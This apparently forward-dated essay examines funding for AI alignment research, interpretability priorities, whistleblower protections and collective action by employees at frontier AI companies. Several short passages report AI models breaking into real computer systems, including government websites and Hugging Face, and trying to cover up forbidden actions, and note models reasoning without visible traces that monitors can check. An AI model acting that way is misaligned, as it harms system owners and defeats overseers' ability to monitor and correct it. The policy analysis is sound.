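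The monitoring could still pay for itself by preventing another break-in. Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on compute to investigate the first one, less than the $20 million of overhead in this example. But OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning runs on hold. An interruption like that can be far more expensive than an investigation. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or more than $100 million a day.

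A company therefore has a selfish reason to fix faults that disrupt its own work. On his blog, thezvi, Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Alex Heath's report that OpenAI slowed down because its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment." The incentive is weaker for faults that nobody has noticed. A model that behaves well only in tests sells as well as one that would also behave well in a crisis, so what a company spends to tell them apart is likely to be a positive tax.

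### Why some research has no buyer

Alignment research is hardest to fund when rivals share the benefit. Suppose a $100 million project would reduce the risk of a catastrophe by an amount worth $60 million to each of four companies. The total benefit would be $240 million, but a company that paid for the project alone would lose $40 million. The four could split the cost, though each would rather let the other three pay. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did set up a joint AI Safety Fund in 2023, with a little over $10 million, some of it from philanthropists.

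Benefits that come late are also worth less to a company. A method that takes five years to develop may arrive after several generations of models have been released and a competitor has taken the market. If managers can't measure a project's progress, they will find it hard to defend its budget against a project that raises a test score this month.

Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high." Anthropic's strategy assumes that a company can resist some of this pressure. Amodei wants rivals to adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and he says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The two accounts are compatible, because Anthropic may spend more on shared benefits than a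 purely profit-seeking company would but still much less than the danger justifies.

### Interpretability research on a deadline

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into components and explaining how those components interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that over the past year the team had moved toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

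The team's main reason is the need to catch and explain bad behavior in Anthropic's current models. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and finding out why often requires knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A model's written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable check. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so researchers want to monitor activity inside the network directly.

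The older agenda had also proved difficult, while Lindsey's team was making progress on tools that translate internal activity into text. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Smith and seven colleagues wrote in December 2025, describes a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where experiments can show whether the work is helping. Google can fund long-term research from its advertising profits, so a lack of money probably doesn't explain the change there.

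These are safety reasons, and a philanthropist who expected dangerous systems within two years might choose the same projects. But competition still matters because it helps determine how much time researchers have. Research that needs ten years is a poor bet if the systems it is meant to make safe will arrive in two. If developers slowed down together and gave researchers ten years, some of the abandoned work might be worth funding again.

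### How much the companies spend on safety

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work on aligning AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the work 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. Fortune (2024) reported the following May, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never kept the promise and that its leadership had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, even though the team's total compute never came close to 20 percent. By then the team's two leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded it.

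OpenAI later described the promise as one to safety research in general, rather than to that team. It had also never made clear what the 20 percent meant. One person told Fortune that it could have been 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year, as Quartz recounts. Either way, the promise covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. If its compute grew at the same rate, the promised amount would have shrunk quickly as a share of the total:

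| Year | If OpenAI gave 20% of its 2023 compute every year | If it gave 5% every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20% | 5% |
| 2024 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 2026 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, it could have been using less than 1 percent of its compute for alignment work by 2026. Promising a share of each year's compute would have avoided this.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that frontier companies report how they divide their compute, and gives the company's own numbers as an example. For one week in July 2026, about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety research, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). For research done by AI systems, the share was about 12 percent.

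Anthropic calls these estimates conservative because they leave out work that improves both safety and capability, and compute for classifiers that block misuse. It adds that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so a small share of compute doesn't necessarily mean a small effort. According to figures Kahn reported, research took about 80 percent of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026, so 6 percent of research compute would be about 5 percent of the total, the share Gan assumes for companies that race.

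A rule that set a minimum share for safety work would need a definition of that work that companies couldn't stretch. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) expect companies to relabel their work if that lets them avoid a limit. Westover and Sheffield would therefore count doubtful cases as capability research, even though this would sometimes penalize real safety work.

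Staff numbers are even harder to compare, because a team's work can continue after the team is disbanded, and a company can keep a team but give it too little compute. In August 2024, Fortune reported that resignations had decimated OpenAI's safety researchers, according to former employee Daniel Kokotajlo. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* reports that the company broke up that team in 2026, but a spokesperson said its six or seven members were doing similar work elsewhere in the company.

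Published research is also an imperfect guide. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* finds that safety's share of what Anthropic publishes has clearly fallen, but notes that this may just be because the company's product teams are publishing more.

Anthropic's transfer of staff in late 2026 is a clearer sign of a change in priorities. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that when the company delayed its next model, it moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment and related projects. These employees could otherwise have been making the next model more capable. Whether the change lasts will depend on how many of them are still doing safety work once training begins in January.

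### Philanthropic and public money

Philanthropists, governments and universities could in principle pay for the alignment work that companies neglect, since they don't have to sell anything, but they have far less to spend than companies do.

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy. It mostly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, who have put roughly $336 million into AI safety. Anthropic spends that much on compute in about three days at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has given more than $150 million, mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributed about $34 million in 2025.

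Anthropic's safety research probably costs more than all of this. If 6 percent of its research computing went to safety throughout the first half of 2026, that computing cost about $580 million, not counting salaries.

Public programs are small too, and some of their money comes from philanthropists or the companies themselves. The UK AI Security Institute created the Alignment Project to fund independent research. The fund had about £27 million by early 2026, including $7.5 million from OpenAI, which said its contribution helped make the fund one of the largest of its kind. In 2023, the US National Science Foundation announced $10.9 million for research on safe AI through a program that Open Philanthropy helped fund.

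The field is correspondingly small. In a 2025 analysis, the researcher Stephen McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, about 600 of them on technical problems and the rest on policy and other work. His count includes staff at AI companies but probably misses many academics. The 100 technical employees Anthropic moved were equivalent to a sixth of the technical field he had counted a year earlier.

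### Short grants and borrowed compute

Independent researchers often live on grants that last three months to a year. MATS, a well-known program that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, runs for about three months, and its more successful participants can get funding for another six months or so.

A short grant leaves little time for research before the next application. Suppose a researcher has six months of funding and a funder takes two months to decide. She has to apply by the end of the fourth month to avoid a gap in her income, so she needs a result by then. She is likely to choose a question she can answer in three months, even if she thinks a harder one matters more. Short grants let funders try out many people cheaply and drop projects that aren't working, but they discourage the slow and uncertain research that companies neglect.

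University researchers with permanent posts can take on longer projects, but doctoral students and postdocs usually depend on someone else's grant. Compute is a problem for all of them. Renting eight advanced AI chips around the clock at $3 an hour each costs about $210,000 a year, which can exceed the salary of the person using them. Eight chips are enough to experiment on small models but far too few to train a frontier model.

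Funding alone wouldn't let independent researchers study the systems that worry them most, because companies keep the inner workings of their best models secret. OpenAI acknowledges that independent researchers often struggle to do work that requires frontier models and a lot of compute, and says it wants to support other approaches outside the companies. Outsiders can study models with downloadable weights and do theoretical work with very little compute, but they can't look inside a company's strongest unreleased model unless the company lets them.

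### Safety money that comes from AI companies

Philanthropy could soon have much more money, most of it from AI. Anthropic's seven founders have all pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. *Frontier Lab Cost Structure*, a wiki page, estimates that these pledges could provide $25 billion to $70 billion at a company valuation of $350 billion. Anthropic listed at more than four times that valuation, so the sum could now exceed $100 billion. This figure is very rough because nobody knows how many of the pledges the founders will keep, when they will sell their shares, or how much they will give to AI safety instead of global health or other causes. But if 1 percent of $100 billion went to AI safety, it would be about three times what Moskovitz and Tuna have given to the field.

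Earlier safety funders also have ties to Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Neither made his original fortune in AI.

Supporters of this kind of funding can argue that it gives researchers independence. Once a founder has sold shares and given the proceeds to a foundation, the company can't take the money back, and researchers living on grants don't answer to the company's managers. Few other donors offer comparable sums. Holding AI shares also has a financial rationale, which some philanthropists call mission hedging. If AI advances faster than expected, the shares will probably rise, so donors will have the most to give when safety work is most urgent.

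Mission hedging creates a conflict of interest while the donor holds the shares. Suppose a foundation has all $10 billion of its endowment in one frontier company and considers funding a campaign for a shared slowdown. If the campaign succeeds and the share price falls by half, the foundation loses $5 billion. Its directors may fund the campaign anyway, but they would be acting against the endowment's financial interest. Researchers who want a grant may also avoid criticizing the company without anyone asking them to.

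The 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX showed the risk of a field depending on one fortune. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become a major donor to AI safety and had invested about $500 million in Anthropic. When FTX failed, its charitable fund shut down and left recipients without money it had promised them. The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 could have a similar but smaller effect, by making donors poorer just as companies look for savings.

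Personal ties can matter as much as shareholdings. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes moving from the largest funder of AI safety to one of the companies whose conduct the field tries to influence. He showed the essay to both organizations' communications staff before publication, but wrote that he spoke only for himself. Such moves spread knowledge and give people who worry about AI some influence inside companies. They also mean that a funder deciding whether to pay for criticism of Anthropic may have former colleagues whose work would be criticized.

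Donors can reduce the conflict of interest by selling their AI shares early and letting others choose who gets the money. METR, which Benton was about to join, takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free model access and compute credits from them. Long grants would also help, because a researcher with five years of guaranteed funding can publish an unwelcome result without worrying about rent.

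## What employees of AI companies risk by objecting

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that dissatisfied members of an organization can leave (exit) or stay and try to change things (voice). Loyalty to the organization makes people put off leaving and gives them a reason to complain first. The possibility of exit can strengthen voice, because managers have more reason to listen to someone they might lose. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most about a problem may leave first, and the organization loses its best critics.

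At an AI company, exit means resigning. Voice can mean objecting inside the company, refusing a task, reporting to an authority or speaking publicly.

Objecting internally breaks no contract, but managers can ignore the objection. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report from that month that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. Objecting can also put the employee's job at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Neither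 outsiders nor her former colleagues can tell who is right, and those colleagues may keep quiet in case objecting got her fired.

Refusing a task is riskier, since most American employers can dismiss someone for not doing the job. An employee with an accommodating manager might get a transfer instead. Jacob Coxon moved from training Anthropic's models to safety research a week before he resigned, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. The employee loses little by transferring, but the company can give the original work to somebody else.

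An employee who reports a concern to the authorities may be sued over a confidentiality agreement. Even one who would win has to find and pay for a lawyer. The US Government Accountability Office found in March 2026 that broad agreements discourage reports even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. Speaking publicly carries the same legal risk with less protection, and it can also make it harder to get another job. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a researcher they won't hire has lost most of the market for her skills.

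Resigning quietly avoids most of these dangers. The employee gives up a salary and any equity that hasn't vested, and may lose a visa.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees who leave a company normally keep their vested equity. In 2024, OpenAI threatened to take it back from people who left without signing a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but Sayidali and colleagues note that the law had offered him little protection. He couldn't have known when he refused that journalists would cover the story, and an employee with a similar choice at a less famous company might get no coverage and lose the equity.

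That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, because many of the risks they feared weren't illegal. They wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with their company's board, regulators and independent experts, and the freedom to go public if no such process existed.

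Even without such an agreement, a private company has another hold over its staff. Employees can't sell their shares on an exchange, so they often have to wait for the company to arrange a sale, and the company can decide who takes part. Anthropic's stock market listing should weaken this hold once its staff are free to sell, but it doesn't change the terms for shares that haven't vested.

### Who is in a precarious position

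People who say that employees are too precarious to object often have very different employees in mind. Some people in the AI industry do have an insecure livelihood or legal status, which is what precarity usually means, but the senior researchers with the most leverage do not.

*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. An engineer earning the median therefore gets between $240,000 and $312,000 a year in cash.

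As an invented example, suppose a senior researcher was granted $1.6 million in shares when she joined, vesting evenly over four years, and the share price has since tripled. After two years she owns $2.4 million in shares and would lose another $2.4 million by leaving. That is a lot of money to give up, and she may have planned her life around it. But she could live for many years on what she already has, so it would be odd to call her financially insecure.

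How much she loses also depends on why she leaves. If she objects only to her own company's conduct, a rival may hire her and replace much of the equity she gave up. But if she objects to the whole AI race, taking that job would mean joining another company she thinks is racing, so she stands to lose more.

A junior engineer on a work visa who is fired for objecting could lose the right to stay in the country. Many foreign employees of AI companies hold an H-1B, a visa that depends on the employer's sponsorship. An H-1B holder who loses a job generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. An engineer with $40,000 in savings, no vested shares and expenses of $6,000 a month would have enough money for more than six months, but could have to leave after two. He might also lose years of progress toward permanent residency.

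The contract workers who write and grade answers for training AI models can be even poorer. In another invented example, a worker earns $18 an hour for 30 hours a week through an agency, or about $2,340 a month. She spends $2,000 of it and has $1,000 saved. She has no equity to lose, but if she complains, the agency can stop sending her work without firing her, and her savings would cover two weeks of spending.

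The engineer and the contract worker probably also have less leverage than the senior researcher. The agency can give the contract worker's tasks to someone else the same day, while the senior researcher's absence might hold up a project. Senior employees also have more access to information about schedules, test results and what executives know. A contract worker may know that graders were told to reward a harmful kind of answer but is unlikely to know how long the next model will spend in testing.

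These employees need different protections because they risk different things. A guarantee that a company can't take back equity would help the senior researcher but not the contract worker. A few months' income could let the contract worker speak, but it wouldn't protect the engineer's visa.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after only four months, and gave up his unvested equity. This made it harder to dismiss his warning as an attempt to promote Anthropic, since he no longer gained from a higher share price. Mills reported that he still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, which he criticized just as sharply.

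He told Mills that his concern was about the future, and that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He didn't accuse the company of a particular violation. His testimony is mainly evidence of what people inside the companies fear and how they talk about rivals, including the "excessive paranoia" he described about OpenAI and China.

Coxon's post on X had more than 115 million views within about a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for controlling systems smarter than the people building them, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger, who did not resign, also put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, according to The News International's *Anthropic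 insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). The newspaper argues that Coxon's warning had more effect than earlier ones because a senior colleague supported it.

Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The News International reported that Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were backing a bill to let regulators demand safety tests and block models that posed a catastrophic risk. That would be a surprising reversal for Cruz, who had fought to stop states from regulating AI, and one newspaper's account is weak evidence for it. By the end of the month, Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

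Julie Steele, a safety employee at OpenAI, publicly agreed that a slowdown was needed. Sam Altman told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI was open to slowing down, perhaps together with other companies, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). On September 25 the company paused training of its most capable models.

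Other events in the same weeks make it hard to credit Coxon with all of this. Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in by one of its models the day after he resigned, and it emerged that OpenAI's agents had entered government websites. OpenAI might have paused after those incidents even if Coxon had kept his job. His resignation probably made it harder for executives to treat the incidents as routine, though nobody can say by how much.

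Others have since left too, including David Robinson, who explained in The Atlantic why he left OpenAI. Matias (2026), a researcher who knows Robinson, took his departure as a sign that he had found the problem too pervasive to solve from inside.

### What happens to whistleblowers in other industries

Research on corporate fraud offers a longer record than the AI industry does. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17 percent of the cases to light, auditors 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, 7 percent.

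Of the employees who blew the whistle on fraud and whose names became public, 82 percent said that they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. The figure may overstate the danger to whistleblowers generally, because it leaves out people who stayed anonymous. It also can't show how many employees noticed a fraud and said nothing.

Money seems to affect how many people come forward. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Health-care companies do a lot of business with the government, and a federal law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of what it recovers, which can be millions of dollars, enough to make up for a ruined career. Someone who reports that a frontier AI company is taking reckless but lawful risks with the public gets no such reward,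 because there is no stolen money to recover. But the SEC pays for information that leads to large penalties, so an employee who could prove that a company had misled investors about safety might qualify.

Equity gives employees a financial reason not to object. Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal found in *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016) that companies gave ordinary staff more stock options in years when they misreported their finances. Among the misreporting companies, those that granted more options were also less likely to face allegations from whistleblowers. The study can't rule out that these companies differed in other ways, but it is plausible that options discourage employees from speaking up, even when nobody threatens them. An employee with $2 million in shares who reveals something that cuts the share price by 5 percent loses $100,000,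 even if the company treats her well afterward.

AI companies pay employees in shares mainly to attract and keep them, but this also gives employees a financial reason to stay silent, whether or not the companies intend it.

Both studies concern fraud, which is illegal and leaves documents behind. An employee who thinks a company is developing AI too quickly usually can't point to a broken law or to documents, which matters a great deal for legal protection.

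### What the law protects

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects two kinds of report. Any employee can report that the company has broken the law, including by making false statements about its safety practices or ignoring its own published safety framework. Employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents can also report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law.

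The law's definition of catastrophic risk, which FindLaw reproduces, is narrow. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to the press. Large companies must offer an anonymous internal channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates and share the reports with their directors every quarter. If a whistleblower shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can also make the company pay the legal fees of an employee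 who wins, according to the statute's text on FindLaw.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that these protections don't cover contractors, whom companies often use to test models. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* argues more broadly that the fine print leaves out many jobs and circumstances. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic took in that much revenue about every five seconds. A lawsuit by the employee could cost a company far more and is probably the stronger deterrent.

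There is no comparable federal law for AI workers. The leading proposal is the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced. It had not become law by August 2026, though two sponsors had tried to add a nearly identical version to the annual defense bill. In *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), Senator Coons's office gave AI companies' restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a main reason for the proposal.

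The bill would protect current employees, former employees and contractors. As LawAI explains, they could report a substantial and specific danger without identifying a law that was broken. Whistleblowers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and double their lost pay. But Gitau and colleagues warn that courts may not count unvested equity as pay, so the remedy might cover only 20 to 30 percent of the real loss. The bill also does not address visas. And because it requires the employee to show that the company failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger, a company could cite almost any response, however cosmetic, as a defense.

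In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learn about through work. It covers contractors and job applicants, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation. Since August 2026 it has also applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act.

| | Who can report | What they can report | Can they go public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees; only some of them for dangers that break no law | Violations of law; specific catastrophic dangers | No |
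| Federal bill | Current and former employees, contractors | Violations of federal law; substantial and specific dangers | No |
| EU directive | Anyone with a work-related connection | Breaches of EU law | Yes, under certain conditions, such as imminent danger |

None of these rules clearly covers a pace that is dangerous but lawful. Suppose a manager in California cuts a safety test from three weeks to three days. If the company has promised three weeks in its published framework, any employee can report the breach. If it has promised nothing, only an employee in the smaller group has protection, and only if she reasonably believes that the shorter test creates a specific danger of the required size. If she instead complains that the company trains a stronger model every few months and that nobody can learn to control such systems so quickly, she may be right, but a court could easily find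 her complaint too general. A company can reduce what its staff may safely report by promising less in its framework.

Coxon's post would not have qualified for protection under SB 53, because it was addressed to the public, it reported no violation, and the danger it described was the direction of the whole industry. He had resigned, so he didn't need protection from dismissal, but a colleague who wanted to post the same words and keep their job would get little help from the law.

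The proposed improvements would fill only part of this gap. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to protect people who go public when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent, and people who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal. An engineer who refused to work on a lawful training run because she thought it reckless would still be unprotected. There is a case against protecting her, since a company can hardly function if every employee can veto lawful work. Legislators could instead outlaw certain kinds of rapid development, and the existing protections would then cover anyone who reported violations.

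Protecting whistleblowers also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on what they report. According to LawAI, California's attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when a company hasn't broken the law.

### Whether the company can simply replace them

Some employees stay because they expect the company to replace anyone who leaves, perhaps with someone less worried. If they are right, they would give up a great deal by resigning without changing anything.

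Salaries suggest that AI employees who object aren't entirely easy to replace. Companies wouldn't pay engineers more than half a million dollars a year if equally good ones were easy to find. In June 2025, Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, although he had reason to exaggerate a rival's offers. Research on scientists in other fields also suggests the best people are hard to replace. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly. The coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and stayed lower.

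Even an employee who is hard to replace may not slow a company down much by resigning. Suppose 20 researchers need a year to finish a project and one of them resigns. The company takes four months to hire a replacement, who then works at half speed for three months. The team loses 5.5 of its 240 person-months, which delays the project by about eight days. If the person who left was the only one who understood a crucial part of the system, the delay could last months. Most employees aren't that hard to replace, and those who are may become easier to replace as AI models take over more of the research.

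Where the person goes also matters. Chang (2026) reported in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that several former OpenAI employees had moved to Anthropic by July 2026, when another senior safety and policy executive was about to leave OpenAI. A capability researcher who makes that move slows one company in the race and speeds up another. If she leaves the industry instead, both companies have one fewer person to hire.

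The replacement argument is more worrying for safety researchers. When one resigns, the company loses a little safety work, rather than the capability work it would lose if someone who trains models left. It may also lose one of the few people who would have objected. Hirschman described this problem, in which the best critics leave first. A safety researcher who still has some influence may do more good by staying, provided that she objects when it matters and notices if nobody is listening any longer. Whether she is doing so is hard to judge from inside the company, especially when staying means that more of her shares vest every few months.

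The argument applies least to what people say after they leave, as Coxon's case suggests. Kokotajlo went on to lead the AI Futures Project, and publishing its proposals for pacing would have been much harder for him while he worked at OpenAI. Few people who resign will attract that much attention, though, and their warnings may become less newsworthy as more people give them.

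## How employees and citizens act together

A company can replace one researcher who resigns, but it would have far more trouble replacing half its researchers if they walked out at once. Somebody has to go first, though, and people often fail to act even when they all want the same thing.

### Free riders and thresholds

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson traced this collective-action problem to free riding, since members share in whatever the group wins even if they did nothing.

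Suppose 1,000 engineers at a frontier company would each pay $50,000 to delay the next model for safety work, and a protest would cost each participant $5,000 in lost pay and goodwill. If they all protest and win, each gains $45,000 overall. But if one extra protester raises the chance of winning by only 0.1 percentage points, joining is worth $50 to her and costs her $5,000.

Olson expected small groups to organize more easily, because each member gets a bigger share of the benefit and the others notice who doesn't take part. Large groups usually need what he called selective incentives, which reward only the people who take part, such as the insurance and legal help that unions give their members. By this reasoning, a handful of AI companies should find it easier than millions of worried voters to pay for lobbyists.

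Some people act anyway, out of duty or anger, and others join once enough people have. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number of others who must be acting before that person joins. In a group of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts alone. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are acting.

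Now suppose the person with threshold 1 has threshold 2 instead. The first person still acts, but nobody is willing to be second, so the other 99 do nothing, even though the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. A lack of protest among employees is therefore poor evidence that they are content.

### Conditional pledges

A conditional pledge binds the people who sign it only once enough others have signed. For example, researchers could give a lawyer signed promises to refuse work on a particular training run. The promises would take effect only if at least 150 people signed by a certain date. If fewer signed, the lawyer would destroy the list.

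Such a pledge could get Granovetter's stalled crowd moving with three signatures. The person with threshold 0 and the two people with threshold 2 agree to act if all three sign. Each signer then acts alongside two others, which is enough to meet a threshold of 2. The person with threshold 3 joins next, and everyone else follows.

The pledge removes the fear of acting alone, but some free riding remains. An engineer who expects 150 colleagues to sign without her can still stay off the list. Requiring more signatures makes each one more likely to be decisive, but it also lets a few holdouts block the plan. Some American states have made a similar pledge in the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. They will give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once the member states hold 270 of the 538 electoral votes.

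The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 forbids most private American employers from punishing employees for acting together over pay or working conditions, even if they have no union. But it excludes supervisors and independent contractors, and it may not cover protests about a product's danger to the public.

### Google and the drone contract

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone surveillance footage. According to Fortune (2018), more than 3,000 employees signed a petition asking Google's chief executive to cancel the work and promise never to build warfare technology. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google introduces 'Artificial Intelligence principles' that prohibit its use in weapons* gives a later count of more than 4,000. About a dozen employees resigned. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google told staff on June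 1 it wouldn't renew the contract but would keep working on Maven until March 2019. Google then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about 85,000 employees at the time, so the signers were less than 5 percent of the staff. They probably succeeded partly because Google could afford to give in. Its executives had played Maven down as a $9 million contract. The Intercept reported that the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year, but even that was only about 0.2 percent of Alphabet's annual revenue. Slowing the development of its main AI models would cost Google far more.

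Google abandoned its concession in February 2025, when it dropped the pledge on weapons and surveillance. Fortune (2025) quotes two Google executives arguing that "democracies should lead in AI development." In spring 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose." Close to 600 employees signed a letter of protest, later rising to about a thousand. Google told staff it was proud to work with the military and went ahead.

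*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) gives several reasons why the staff had less influence this time. Layoffs had weakened their bargaining position. A former employee who resigned over Maven said Google responded to that protest by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A researcher at Google DeepMind said many colleagues didn't even know about the new deal. Employees who would join a protest only after enough others had joined are unlikely to do so if they can't see who else is taking part.

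Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labeled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered defense contractors to stop using its products. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees had signed a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided" to try to keep their companies from giving in separately (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*), but both companies accepted the Pentagon's terms.

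### OpenAI's staff and Sam Altman

OpenAI's employees had much more success in November 2023, after the board removed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. He was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

The threat was believable because Microsoft had said it would hire all of them. Many also stood to lose money if Altman didn't return, because investors had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his removal put the sale in doubt. Nobody can say how many employees signed out of loyalty and how many for the money. Once nine in ten colleagues had signed, refusing may have felt riskier than signing.

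The episode showed that AI researchers acting together can defeat a board in less than a week. But they weren't asking for a slowdown, and they could use the same power to prevent one. If a board halted development and the share price looked likely to fall, employees with a lot of equity might threaten to leave for a company that was still developing AI.

### What the 2026 letter asks for

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Jacob Coxon signed it. Coxon resigned six weeks later.

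*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a signed statement, warns that AI could soon automate AI research and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to control it. It says competition discourages any company or country from slowing alone. It asks only that the US government "support an international effort" to develop technical and governance tools for pacing "the frontier of automated AI development."

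The AI workers want to be able to slow down later, with a neutral party to check that everyone does. They don't ask anyone to slow down now, and they name no circumstances in which they promise to stop work themselves. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

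*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reports that the letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports 1,324 by August 2. Those are large numbers for a petition but small shares of the workforce. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reproduces an early estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's.

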